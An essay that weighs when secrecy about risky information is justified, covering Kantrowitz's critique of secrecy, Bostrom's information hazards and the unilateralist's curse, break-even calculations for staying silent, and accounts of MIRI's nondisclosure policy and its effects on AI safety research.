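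Joshi cites research on group decisions in which people tended to discuss what everybody already knew and to neglect facts that only one member had. This is partly because raising such facts is socially risky, but a group could also miss them just because fewer people are able to bring them up. A chairman who asks each engineer in turn for one thing that worries them would therefore do some good even if nobody was afraid to speak.

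Joshi goes further, saying that a group under pressure to support one conclusion can be right only by accident. This is true in the sense that the group would have reached the conclusion whatever the evidence, but it doesn't follow that the conclusion is doubtful. Suppose eight of ten arguments support the claim that a danger is real and two oppose it. A group that heard all ten would put the probability of the danger at 92 per cent, and hiding both opposing arguments would raise it to 96. Pressure distorts the conclusion most when the full evidence is fairly even, but people who have heard only one side can't tell whether it is.

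Joshi weighs the duty to speak mostly against harms to the speaker, such as losing friends or a job. An information hazard may harm strangers who had no say. His argument is therefore much stronger against a doubter staying silent for fear of disapproval than against someone withholding dangerous technical details.

### What secrecy does to the people who keep secrets

People who keep secrets have information that others lack, but Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy eventually damages their judgement too. Kantrowitz, a physicist, expected open societies to develop better technology than secretive ones. He took his title from Niels Bohr, who had called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Openness also helps a country's enemies, but Kantrowitz claimed that the country itself gains more.

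Kantrowitz starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science progresses by trying out ideas and eliminating errors. Some errors are easy to correct because no powerful person objects. Kantrowitz uses the term "cherished errors" for those that powerful people want to keep for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error at conferences and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute stays inside the organisation, where the person with more power usually wins. For example, a junior engineer who thinks the director's favourite design won't work can't take the argument to outside experts.

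Secrecy also protects misconduct. In 1982 President Reagan issued an order that forbade officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes. Kantrowitz read the list of prohibitions as a guide to what secrecy is useful for. He thought such abuses spread gradually, as people see their colleagues benefit without getting caught, so a new organisation can do well in secret for a while because its members bring good habits with them. He explained the success of secret science in the Second World War this way.

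As a remedy, he wanted the government to pay for separate, unclassified research on the science behind secret programmes. He accepted that a navy should hide the positions of its submarines, and he did not propose publishing weapon designs. The success of the Strategic Defense Initiative, for example, Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, depended on whether an enemy could fool it with decoys. The research on decoys was secret, so the public heard only rival experts making claims it could not check. Open research would have given people a basis for judging these claims without revealing any particular decoy.

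Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness, because they make their careers by publishing. He also offered little evidence. His best example was Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who had objected to open research on codes. Inman feared that a few mathematicians working in public would show other countries that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz inferred that Inman expected those countries' secret agencies to miss what the mathematicians would find, and asked why the NSA should be any different.

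A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum offers a possible answer. It says that the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking method, years before open researchers published it. The reply also mentions that physicists stopped publishing some of their early work on nuclear fission, which may have given the American bomb project a decisive lead over its rivals.

The forum member who had reviewed Kantrowitz's essay pointed out that the bomb project fits his theory, since it was new, short and under wartime pressure. To refute him, critics would need successes from organisations that had worked in secret for decades. The discovery at the NSA may be one, since the agency dates from 1952. The reviewer had already objected that private companies develop most of their products in secret and often do it well. Perhaps they are under more pressure to correct their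 mistakes, because customers can refuse to buy the result.

Both sides agreed that secrecy does harm, and that the main uncertainty was whether the harm grows. Suppose secrecy brings an organisation 10 units of benefit a year. If it also does a steady 4 units of harm, the organisation should keep it up indefinitely. If the harm starts at 4 and rises by 1 every year, it will exceed the benefit from the eighth year onwards, and by then the people who could end the secrecy may be the ones who depend on it. The reply found no sign that the NSA or the big defence contractors were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. It conceded that larger budgets might have hidden a decline, but argued that Kantrowitz's supporters should have to show that one had happened.

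That would be difficult because, as noted in the reply, nobody can observe all the relevant evidence or take a fair sample of it. People who waste money in secret will also try to hide the waste, so the reviewer expected more of it than outsiders can see. But an agency that has broken an enemy's code will hide that too, since the enemy would change the code if it found out. Outsiders know that the record omits both failures and successes, but they don't know how many of each.

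## When is it right to keep a risk topic quiet?

People who favour silence about some AI risks can accept that secrecy distorts judgement, that a ban starts rumours and that a one-sided record misleads readers. They can still argue that sharing certain information would do more harm than keeping it secret.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can do harm. He did not estimate how common or serious these harms are, and he thought the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. He also noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Readers can therefore use his catalogue to check for possible harms, but it is not a case for censorship.

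### Details, ideas and attention

Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for the danger from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable physicist who heard in the 1930s that splitting atoms could power a bomb might have worked out much of the rest. Sometimes just seeing that something works is enough to help a rival, who no longer has to fear wasting years on a dead end.

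An "attention hazard" can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who publicly discuss which one worries them most help him choose. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start new projects, mentions the poisoning of Tylenol, a painkiller sold in capsules, in its digest of information hazards. People could have poisoned the capsules for years, but cases came all at once after the method was publicised. The fact that information is already online is therefore a weaker reason to publish it again than it may seem.

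Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts often backfire, because an enemy who notices the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is another famous failure, so it shows that bans can backfire but not how often they do.

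With viruses and bombs, the main fear is a malicious or careless reader. AI adds a danger that doesn't depend on bad intentions. Bostrom expected a machine with greater general reasoning ability than humans to threaten humanity's existence through its own intelligence. If he is right, a researcher who publishes a way to make AI more capable could contribute to a disaster even if every reader means well. He compares such researchers to the physicists who entered the field for the joy of discovery and later found themselves complicit in the bombing of Hiroshima.

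Some people also worry that writing about threats of mass suffering could give the idea to a future artificial superintelligence (ASI). *ASI Already Knows About Torture* defends open discussion, arguing that conventional threats would take fewer resources and work better, and that most people would not give in to a threat against simulated beings. The title suggests a simpler reason, that people can't keep an idea from a machine that would think of it anyway.

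### Publication cannot be undone

A researcher can delay publishing a finding and still publish it later, but can't make everyone forget it once it is out. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) write in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, but the project continued without him.

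Because silence keeps both options open, it can be right to wait even when publishing would probably do good. In the earlier example of a researcher whose result has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 6 units of harm, publishing today has an expected benefit of 2 units. Now suppose that she could find out within a year whether the result is dangerous, and publish only if it is safe. If the delay costs 3 of the 10 units of good, waiting is worth

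0.5 × (10 − 3) = 3.5.

She should wait, and this remains true as long as the delay costs less than 6 units.

The calculation assumes that she will learn something during the year. She may not, because the outsiders who could correct her haven't seen the work, which was Kantrowitz's complaint about secret projects. The calculation also assumes that most of the benefit will still be available when she publishes.

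Keeping quiet about a risk can also be irreversible, because the chance to fix it early may not return. In a debate about information hazards on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant gave the example of C, a widely used programming language in which it is easy to write insecure programs. If someone had foreseen how hackers would exploit this and had persuaded the designers to change the language early on, programmers would not now be struggling with a huge stock of insecure code. The participant thought this problem arises when a threat is small at first but grows as a technology spreads and people come to depend on it. He could not think of a case in biotechnology. AI seems a better fit, since a flaw in a common training method would be easier to correct before the industry relied on it.

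### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group of careful people can publish too much. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think the discovery is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The scientist most optimistic about publishing has effectively made the decision for the whole group.

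The "unilateralist's curse" is that when any one of several people can act alone, the act happens too often, because the person who most overrates it decides. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose that publishing something would do harm, and that each of ten people has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore

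1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

If about ten people independently decide whether to reveal a secret that should be kept, and each is right nine times out of ten, the secret gets out about two times out of three. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased, since people who are equally likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic still produce the same result. In a model where people's estimates are normally distributed around the truth, Bostrom and colleagues found that four people can be enough to give a moderately harmful act an even chance of happening.

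One of the paper's historical examples is a dispute about secrecy. In the late 1970s, people believed that only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of a magazine called *The Progressive* thought this secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. They pieced the mechanism together and published it, reasoning that the benefit outweighed the help it would give to countries that wanted the bomb. The paper leaves open whether they were right, but their decision alone was enough to override the four governments' choice to keep the mechanism secret.

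People who know about the curse can require a larger expected benefit before they act. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever she expects any benefit. If four people could act, each should wait until the expected benefit is as large as the typical error in their estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that rational people would make some such allowance anyway, but would still do far better by taking a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because height is unrelated to optimism. Talking it over is the obvious remedy, but it may be impossible if telling the others might itself do harm.

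The 65 per cent figure depends on the ten people making their mistakes independently. If the same faulty argument would convince all of them, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication falls back to 10 per cent. The curse also arises only when other people are able to publish, so a researcher who is the only one to know something needs to worry only about her own errors.

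Armstrong (2016) agreed with the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, but thought that society often deals with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing, which is designed to catch side effects. The curse matters most when no later step would catch the mistake. Armstrong's examples were very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fell into all three categories.

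### When anyone can veto

The same arithmetic is a reason for less caution when any one person can block an act. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world will weep for him. A single giantess refuses, so he stays. Bostrom and colleagues treat such cases as the same problem in reverse.

Now suppose that publishing would do good, that each of the ten people has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, and that any one of them can veto it. The chance of wrongful suppression is again 65 per cent. The table compares three ways of deciding, assuming that the ten people judge independently.

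| Who decides | Chance that they publish something harmful | Chance that they suppress something useful |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can publish | 65% | almost none |
| Six of the ten must agree to publish | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Any one person can veto | almost none | 65% |

So the curse is an argument against letting one person decide for everyone, rather than for secrecy. Davis (2020) made this point in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, published on LessWrong, where people often cited the curse as a reason not to post. Whether too much or too little gets released depends on who has the power to act. An organisation will release too much if any employee can publish, and too little if ten managers must all approve. A forum can make both mistakes, because any user can post something dangerous and any moderator can delete something useful. Deleting a post also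 comes too late to keep it from people who have already read it.

A vote is a good compromise in theory, but it works badly when only experts can recognise the danger. One LessWrong participant pointed out that experts who want other users to vote against a dangerous post have to explain what is wrong with it. In the Effective Altruism Forum debate, a participant recommended reaching consensus before publishing anything dangerous. When someone pointed out that this gives everybody a veto, he accepted that a vote would probably be better. He suspected that the required majority should be larger when the information is more likely to do harm.

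The LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that many pressures already stop people from acting alone. People want to fit in, they are loyal to their friends, and they can lose money, promotion or their freedom if they dissent. A general rule against acting alone would add to this pressure, so the essay argues that people who want silence should base their case on specific harms.

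Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may not support their rule. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the other officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would do no good, so he would have lost a vote among them. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the lone dissenters whose actions turned out well and forget the rest. They add that scientists, who now win prizes for originality, may need more restraint than they did when the Church discouraged independent thought.

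Ellsberg's case is also a poor test of the model, which assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A commenter on the essay observed that many who chose not to leak the papers were involved in what the papers revealed. Another commenter advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A vote can correct individual errors only if people have made up their own minds first, so members must be free to disagree with the group even if they aren't free to publish.

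### How likely must the harm be?

The decision can be reduced to a simple rule. Let C be the cost of staying silent, H the harm that publication might do, and p the probability that it does that harm. The expected harm from publishing is p × H, so silence pays when

p > C/H.

If silence does 1 unit of harm and publishing could do 1,000, silence is the better choice whenever the chance of that larger harm is above 0.1 per cent. Someone could be 99.8 per cent sure that publishing is safe and still be right to keep quiet. This is the strongest argument for restraint, and it doesn't require anyone to think that the danger is likely.

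A secrecy bias can distort estimates of p, because people deciding whether to release information may overrate the danger, perhaps out of loss aversion. If they overstate p tenfold, a true probability of 0.1 per cent will seem to them like 1 per cent, so they should keep quiet only if their estimate is above 1 per cent. This correction could change the decision in a borderline case, but not for someone who puts the danger at 20 per cent.

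The factor of ten is an illustration, since nobody has measured how far people overrate such dangers. People may also underrate them. Bostrom describes, but does not endorse, a policy of letting outsiders help decide which research to promote, on the grounds that scholars are very likely to be biased in favour of their own fields. If researchers understate p tenfold, they should keep quiet whenever their estimate is above 0.01 per cent.

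Secrecy can also distort what other people believe, and C, the harm done by silence, should include that. If the rumours and the one-sided record raise C from 1 unit to 5, the threshold for staying quiet rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If the people deciding also overestimate the probability tenfold, they would need an estimate above 5 per cent to justify silence.

A rule that weighs the expected harm from discussion against the harm from silence gives strange results when the possible harm from discussion is human extinction. If extinction is a billion times worse than the harm from silence, a one-in-a-billion chance that discussion would cause it is enough to justify silence. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so any vague fear would be enough to justify it.

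Silence can also make extinction more likely, by leaving people unprepared. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, suggested measuring both effects as changes in the probability of extinction. Suppose that discussing a danger raises that probability by 1 in 10,000, because it gives someone the idea, and lowers it by 3 in 10,000, because other people prepare. Discussion is then safer, however much harm we assign to extinction.

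Nonlinear's digest includes a rougher rule that needs no probabilities. People can freely share information that could not have a large effect. If information could have a large effect but others already know it or soon will, it is better to control what people do with it, as laws against building nuclear weapons do. People should consider restricting the information itself only if it is both powerful and rare. Even then, they have options between silence and full publication, such as releasing part of it or telling only those who could build a defence.

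### Strategy in public, details in private

Turchin proposed one such middle course on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wanted people to openly discuss the risks to humanity and strategies for preventing them, but to leave dangerous technical details unpublished. People planning a defence need a complete list of the dangers, while an attacker needs the details of only one. Turchin also thought that secrecy makes it impossible to compare risks. In his view, people overrate the danger from asteroids because they hear a lot about it, and underrate the danger from biology because they hear little.

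Turchin doubted that amateurs could reveal much. If someone with no training in a field thinks of a danger in one day, the experts have probably thought of it already. A hostile government's secret service can certainly do better than a layman using Wikipedia. He advised anyone with a new and worrying idea to check whether it had already been published, and then to ask a respected scientist in private.

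Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, strongly disagreed. He saw no clear line between general ideas and technical details, because thinking of a method may be harder than carrying it out. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. Attackers are also not all as capable as a secret service. A typical criminal "is no mastermind", Lewis wrote, and might pick up an idea that every expert finds obvious. Even a remark that nobody seems to be discussing a certain technology could prompt the wrong person to look into it.

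Lewis also thought that public discussion adds little, because in biology the people who can reduce a given risk are usually few and easy to identify, such as particular academics and officials. He recommended telling them first, since telling everyone might cause alarm or offend the scientists whose help is needed.

Turchin and Lewis both appealed to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that owns it before telling the public. Turchin emphasised that the flaw is eventually published if the company doesn't respond, while Lewis emphasised that nobody should publicise it until there is a fix. Lewis also warned that fixing a weakness in biology may be much harder than updating software.

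Lewis makes the stronger argument about details, at least in biology. His point about telling only a few people is less persuasive for AI, because laws on AI need support from politicians and voters, who can't judge a danger they have never heard of. Turchin himself gave AI risk as an example of a subject so widely known that discussing it is no longer hazardous. That is true of the general danger, though not of every new idea about it.

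Asking someone in private is also harder than it sounds. One participant found that the best thinkers were too busy to reply. His friends assured him that a text of his was harmless, but people who didn't know him thought it was harmful. An adviser might also approve a dangerous idea after wrongly deciding that it was false. The same participant suggested a committee of trusted people with a public address, which would answer everyone promptly. Another participant passed on the advice to treat a dangerous idea like a software update, telling three people with good judgement first and then gradually telling more.

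### Keeping AI ideas among trusted researchers

The LessWrong post that told people to stop publishing ideas about AI proposed a much stricter rule than Turchin's or Lewis's. Under this rule, nearly all ideas and research results, including work meant to make AI safer, would stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. The reasoning is that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, and that making it safe is harder. A discovery useful for both purposes will therefore mostly help the people who ignore safety, making it harder for safety researchers to finish first even if it speeds up their work.

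The author also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, arguing that if a ship has "85% sailed", people shouldn't bring that up to 87%. Drawing more attention to a public idea can still add risk, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

A commenter objected that secrecy could slow safety research far more than it slows the work of making AI more powerful. Suppose that 1,000 people work on making AI more powerful and 100 equally able people work on making it safe. If all 100 changed sides, they would speed up the dangerous work by only 10 per cent, whereas if they stopped publishing, their own progress might fall by 50 per cent.

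Another participant replied that safety research can advance AI capabilities far more than its size would suggest. He cited training AI systems on human ratings of their answers, a technique that safety researchers had worked on and that helped OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a popular product. The commenter doubted that this example supported the claim. The argument depends on whether such cases are typical, and the participants had only a few examples.

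Other critics thought that researchers overrate the danger of their own ideas. AI companies have more ideas than they can use and don't know which ones work, so they will probably ignore an outsider's suggestion that has no experiment behind it. One critic added that people who are too scared to test an idea may keep overestimating it. If so, excessive secrecy can sustain itself, because the researcher never learns that the idea wasn't worth hiding.

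The proposal also lacked a system for sharing ideas privately. Its author admitted this and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves until one existed. The critic who had worried about untested ideas suggested that researchers form organisations whose members trust one another, share everything internally, and think about the risks before releasing anything more widely. The author later explained that the post was meant to make people weigh the decision to publish, because many did so without thinking much about the consequences. Even some of the post's critics agreed with this much more modest request.

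### Is a forum ban futile?

One LessWrong user thought that banning dangerous ideas from the site was pointless, because once the groundwork for a discovery exists, several people usually make it at about the same time. The user argued that unless everyone doing dangerous AI research joined LessWrong, a ban would only ensure that someone less scrupulous published first. Rotblat's case supports the claim about simultaneous discovery, since he correctly assumed that other physicists were doing similar experiments. Turchin reported that his friends had twice come up with ideas like Roko's basilisk on their own.

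The same user pointed out that Scientology requires years of initiation and thousands of dollars in fees before it reveals its inner doctrines, yet anyone can now download them in ten minutes. Another user answered that the recipe for Coca-Cola is much harder to find. He argued that secrets last when the people who know them gain by keeping them. An employee of an AI company may have that incentive, but an anonymous forum user usually doesn't.

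The objection is easier to assess with one more term in the break-even rule. Let q be the share of the expected harm that silence would actually prevent. Silence then pays when

p > C/(q × H).

If there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else will soon publish the idea and do the same harm, silence has only a 10 per cent chance of preventing that harm, so q is 0.1. With the earlier figures, the threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, or to 10 per cent if the people judging overstate the danger tenfold. When others are likely to publish, the danger should therefore be more serious before silence is imposed, but silence can still be worthwhile.

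Lewis thought that a delay is usually worthwhile, and that people should publish first only if they know that someone else is about to. Assuming that others will publish anyway is risky, because if ten people know a secret and each reasons that another is bound to reveal it, all ten may publish something that each would have preferred to keep quiet.

A forum ban can also spread the idea it is meant to contain, as the ban on Roko's post seems to have done. A ban that has this effect isn't worth imposing, however dangerous the idea is.

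## What has secrecy done in AI safety research since 2018?

In November 2018, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. The decision kept years of work by paid researchers from nearly everyone else in their field, while the earlier ban on Roko's post had kept only one argument off one website. Former insiders have since described working under such rules, and other organisations have tried rules of their own. Nobody has run the same project both in secret and in public, so it is hard to separate the effects of secrecy from other causes of success or failure.

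### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), called the institute's new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as the most extreme reaction yet in a field where people routinely post their papers online.

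Soares described the secret work in general terms but withheld the technical details. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers usually use to train AI, which adjusts a system little by little until it makes fewer errors. Developers often can't tell what a system trained this way has learned. MIRI wanted a method that would be just as widely useful but easier to understand and control.

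One reason for the secrecy was that the work might help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower limit for the answer to a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but never makes a computer faster. Probability theory helped people discover the methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph. MIRI's ideas might resemble either, and it could take years to find out which, so Soares favoured long delays before publication.

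Soares also thought secrecy would help researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding an idea because they hadn't yet worked out whether it was dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. Critics of secrecy on LessWrong had complained that avoiding risky ideas spoils people's reasoning about everything else. Soares accepted much the same premise but concluded instead that a group should keep its conversations private so that its members needn't censor their thoughts.

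The evidence for this benefit is researchers' own reports. Retreats may be productive for other reasons, and MIRI staff later suggested that much of the energy of such events comes from their novelty and brevity.

Soares's remaining reasons had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few people outside MIRI seemed to want them. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could safely wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce those observations to a few equations.

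He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. It would do less to help researchers elsewhere, and keeping secrets would take effort. Even so, he predicted that the research would go faster overall. He added that he was explaining what he believed, not giving an argument meant to persuade any rational person in his position.

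In practice the rule may have been milder than it sounds. One defender said that if everyone on a project thought a result should obviously be public, it should be published without any bureaucracy. A MIRI-funded researcher who set their own publication rules reported making the vast majority of their work public. The researcher also thought it fair to judge organisations like MIRI only by what they publish.

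### What became of the secret research

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

Secrecy is not on his list, although it could have contributed to poor execution or allowed a flawed theory to survive. The people who made the list had also chosen the secrecy policy, and outsiders couldn't check their diagnosis. But ambitious research often fails when it is done openly too. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of the approaches others had published, so by their standards openness had not produced much success either.

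MIRI's leaders gave up their own favourite project after about three years and said so publicly. This doesn't quite fit Kantrowitz's theory that powerful people will protect their favourite mistakes when science is secret. Outside critics might have persuaded them to stop sooner, but nobody can tell without seeing the work.

MIRI did not have the expected trouble with funding, at least in 2020. It received $4.38 million that year from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold its usual formal fundraiser. A new charity without established donors would probably find it harder to raise money for research it refused to describe.

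Secrecy also left other researchers with an incomplete view of MIRI's research. MIRI warned readers that its published work was unrepresentative of the whole, so they knew the evidence was filtered but not how the unpublished part would change their conclusions. In *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that in some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, what had failed or how.

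Publishing failures can save other researchers from repeating them. If it takes three researchers two years to establish that an approach doesn't work, five such groups working unaware of one another will spend 30 researcher-years learning what one group could have told the rest after six. Publishing a failure also tells the builders of dangerous AI which approaches to avoid, but it usually helps them much less than publishing a working method would.

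### A team that couldn't tell whose ideas it was using

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes a later project in more detail. Kwa belonged to a small team that Soares loosely supervised in 2022 and 2023. Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but needed Soares's approval to share his. Soares also kept most of his technical ideas from the team because he thought they were too close to ideas that would make AI more powerful.

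The project's goal was to learn to think like Soares, so the team could rarely tell his ideas from their own. According to Kwa, sharing anything would have required a long conversation about which insights came from which. This strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

When the team eventually showed its work to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had known about them. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect many easy discoveries. This is probably the clearest example at MIRI of secrecy delaying the correction of a mistake.

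Kwa blamed secrecy, but also the team's inexperience, its lack of concrete questions and the difficulty of communicating with Soares. His colleague Jeremy Gillen thought poor communication had roughly halved the team's speed, but he found the secrecy rules basically reasonable. He also said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. Both agreed the project had fallen short. Soares said he had been reluctant to give the team much personal attention and had only grudgingly agreed to occasional mentoring.

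A member of the team later put rough numbers on the fear behind the rules. Soares's way of thinking might be useful for building powerful AI, and it might spread from safety researchers to AI companies. The member guessed that, if it was useful, it had a 15 per cent chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50 per cent chance if the team talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying each figure by the chance that the way of thinking was useful gives the risk:

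| Chance that it was useful | Risk if careful | Risk if talking to many people | Risk added by talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (the member's earlier view) | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 points |
| 15% (after the project) | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 points |

The member had become less confident in some of the methods, which cut the estimated danger of talking by two thirds. Outside criticism might have had the same effect months earlier. Silence could still have been justified, because under the break-even rule an added risk of 5.25 per cent is enough if the possible harm is more than about 19 times the loss from keeping quiet. The member also admitted that it is hard to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance in such cases, and an error of that size would change the answer.

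Kwa proposed instead that a team work in public until it began to get impressive results and only then go private, because he thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once. This rule would have given his team the criticism it needed. It would be less suitable for a project whose early ideas are enough for a stronger group to complete the work.

### Forecasts with secret reasons

A research group that announces a forecast but withholds its reasons is asking outsiders to take its word, which it doesn't do by merely keeping its methods private. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticised this practice on LessWrong. She described an AI organisation that expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, probably within 20 years, and said that many of its reasons were secret because they would help others build AGI sooner.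 A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

Taylor did not think that most of the people involved were consciously lying. She thought that early forecasts attract money and attention, so people persuade themselves to believe them. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project later received €1.3 billion from the European Union. By 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

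That example supports her point about money but not one about secrecy, since the founder made his prediction in a public talk. More relevant to secrecy, she reported that a respected person in the field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, in case this made AI arrive sooner. Taylor thought the arguments for an early date were weak. If other doubters got the same advice and followed it, the public record would contain too few objections to early forecasts. She described only one such conversation, so it is impossible to say how often this happened.

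A MIRI employee, speaking personally, defended some secrecy. The employee argued that if someone expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would work well together, saying so could prompt another person to combine them. The employee conceded that someone who stays silent might not learn that the combination has already been tried and didn't work. But the employee thought private discussion would catch some such mistakes, and was not convinced that public discussion would catch many more.

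The employee also pointed out that people who prepare for AGI to arrive early may not think an early arrival is likely. A patient with a 5 per cent chance of Lyme disease may sensibly get treatment at once. Outsiders who see a group working urgently but don't hear its reasons could easily think it expects AGI sooner than it does.

Another commenter listed four costs of keeping forecasts private:

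- Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong about the future, and so to work on the wrong problems.
- People waste time working out the same arguments for themselves and guessing why others disagree.
- Researchers find it harder to coordinate, because they don't know what everyone else knows.
- Outsiders, including other AI researchers, take the field less seriously.

The reaction of Taylor's colleague is slight evidence of the last drawback. The others are plausible, but nobody in the discussion had measured them. The commenter suggested that forecasters compromise by publishing their probabilities and stating how much of their reasoning they are withholding. If a forecaster says that four fifths of her case rests on public evidence, critics can at least examine that part. The commenter also noted that the more likely a forecast is to be wrong, the less dangerous it is to publish the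 reasons for it, and the MIRI employee agreed.

People can also read too much into a missing reason. According to the employee, the United States justified its Space Shuttle with obviously implausible claims about saving money, so Soviet officials assumed it had a secret military use and built a copy to be ready for that use. The employee told the story to show how much a rival can infer from a strategy. On this account, though, the secret use did not exist, so the story also shows people overrating something because they thought it was secret.

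MIRI later published part of what the commenter had asked for. In late 2023 it polled most of its researchers, whose forecasts for AGI had a median of nine years away and an average of 14.6, but it gave no breakdown of their reasons. Some people at MIRI had also found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, even though they already thought AGI might come soon. If secrecy had been protecting unreasonably early forecasts, they would more likely have found the models less impressive than expected. Taylor may still have been right that in 2019 outsiders had no good reason to trust the forecasts.

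### Taylor's account of secrecy at MIRI

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In 2021 she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation). She wrote that she had said little about those years before, largely out of fear. She found it easier to speak because a former member of another group, Leverage Research, had just described her own experiences there. Taylor left MIRI the year before Soares announced the new policy, so her account covers earlier practices and can't show what that policy did.

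Much of the argument that followed was about a rule that researchers should not ask one another what they were working on. Taylor said the rule was compulsory. She argued that it hid only who was working on a secret project, and that a rival who found this out would learn almost nothing about how to build an AI. In her view, MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying which one. Because she thought the rule was so poorly suited to its official purpose, she inferred another motive, such as controlling people by isolating them.

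Her account of the rule is first-hand testimony. Readers can judge her criticism of it for themselves, and it seems a good one if her account is accurate. The inference about motives is much weaker, because organisations often adopt clumsy rules without wanting to control anybody. One commenter had the impression that many researchers preferred to say nothing because this was easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say.

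Other replies compared MIRI with organisations that keep more secrets. One commenter familiar with military work thought the rules sounded normal. Taylor answered that mainstream institutions often act against their own stated aims, so copying them proves little. Another commenter, who had spoken to many people about Leverage, thought it had been drastically more secretive than MIRI. Neither comparison shows whether MIRI's rules helped its research.

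In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor responded to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had attributed her mental health problems to another person's influence rather than to MIRI. Readers gave his comment 382 points, while the score of her original post fell from more than 200 to 61. Taylor concluded that people felt he had discredited her. The votes show which explanation readers preferred, but most readers could not have known what caused her illness. Even a correct explanation would not establish whether the rule against asking questions had led researchers to false conclusions.

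### Writing the rules down

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal policy on hazardous information in 2022, partly to encourage accountability. It thought organisations training large AI models should be extremely careful not to speed up dangerous progress, and that making its commitment public would expose it to shame if it broke its own rules. It also hoped that publishing the policy would make it easier to collaborate with other organisations. The company acknowledged that secrecy can reduce productivity.

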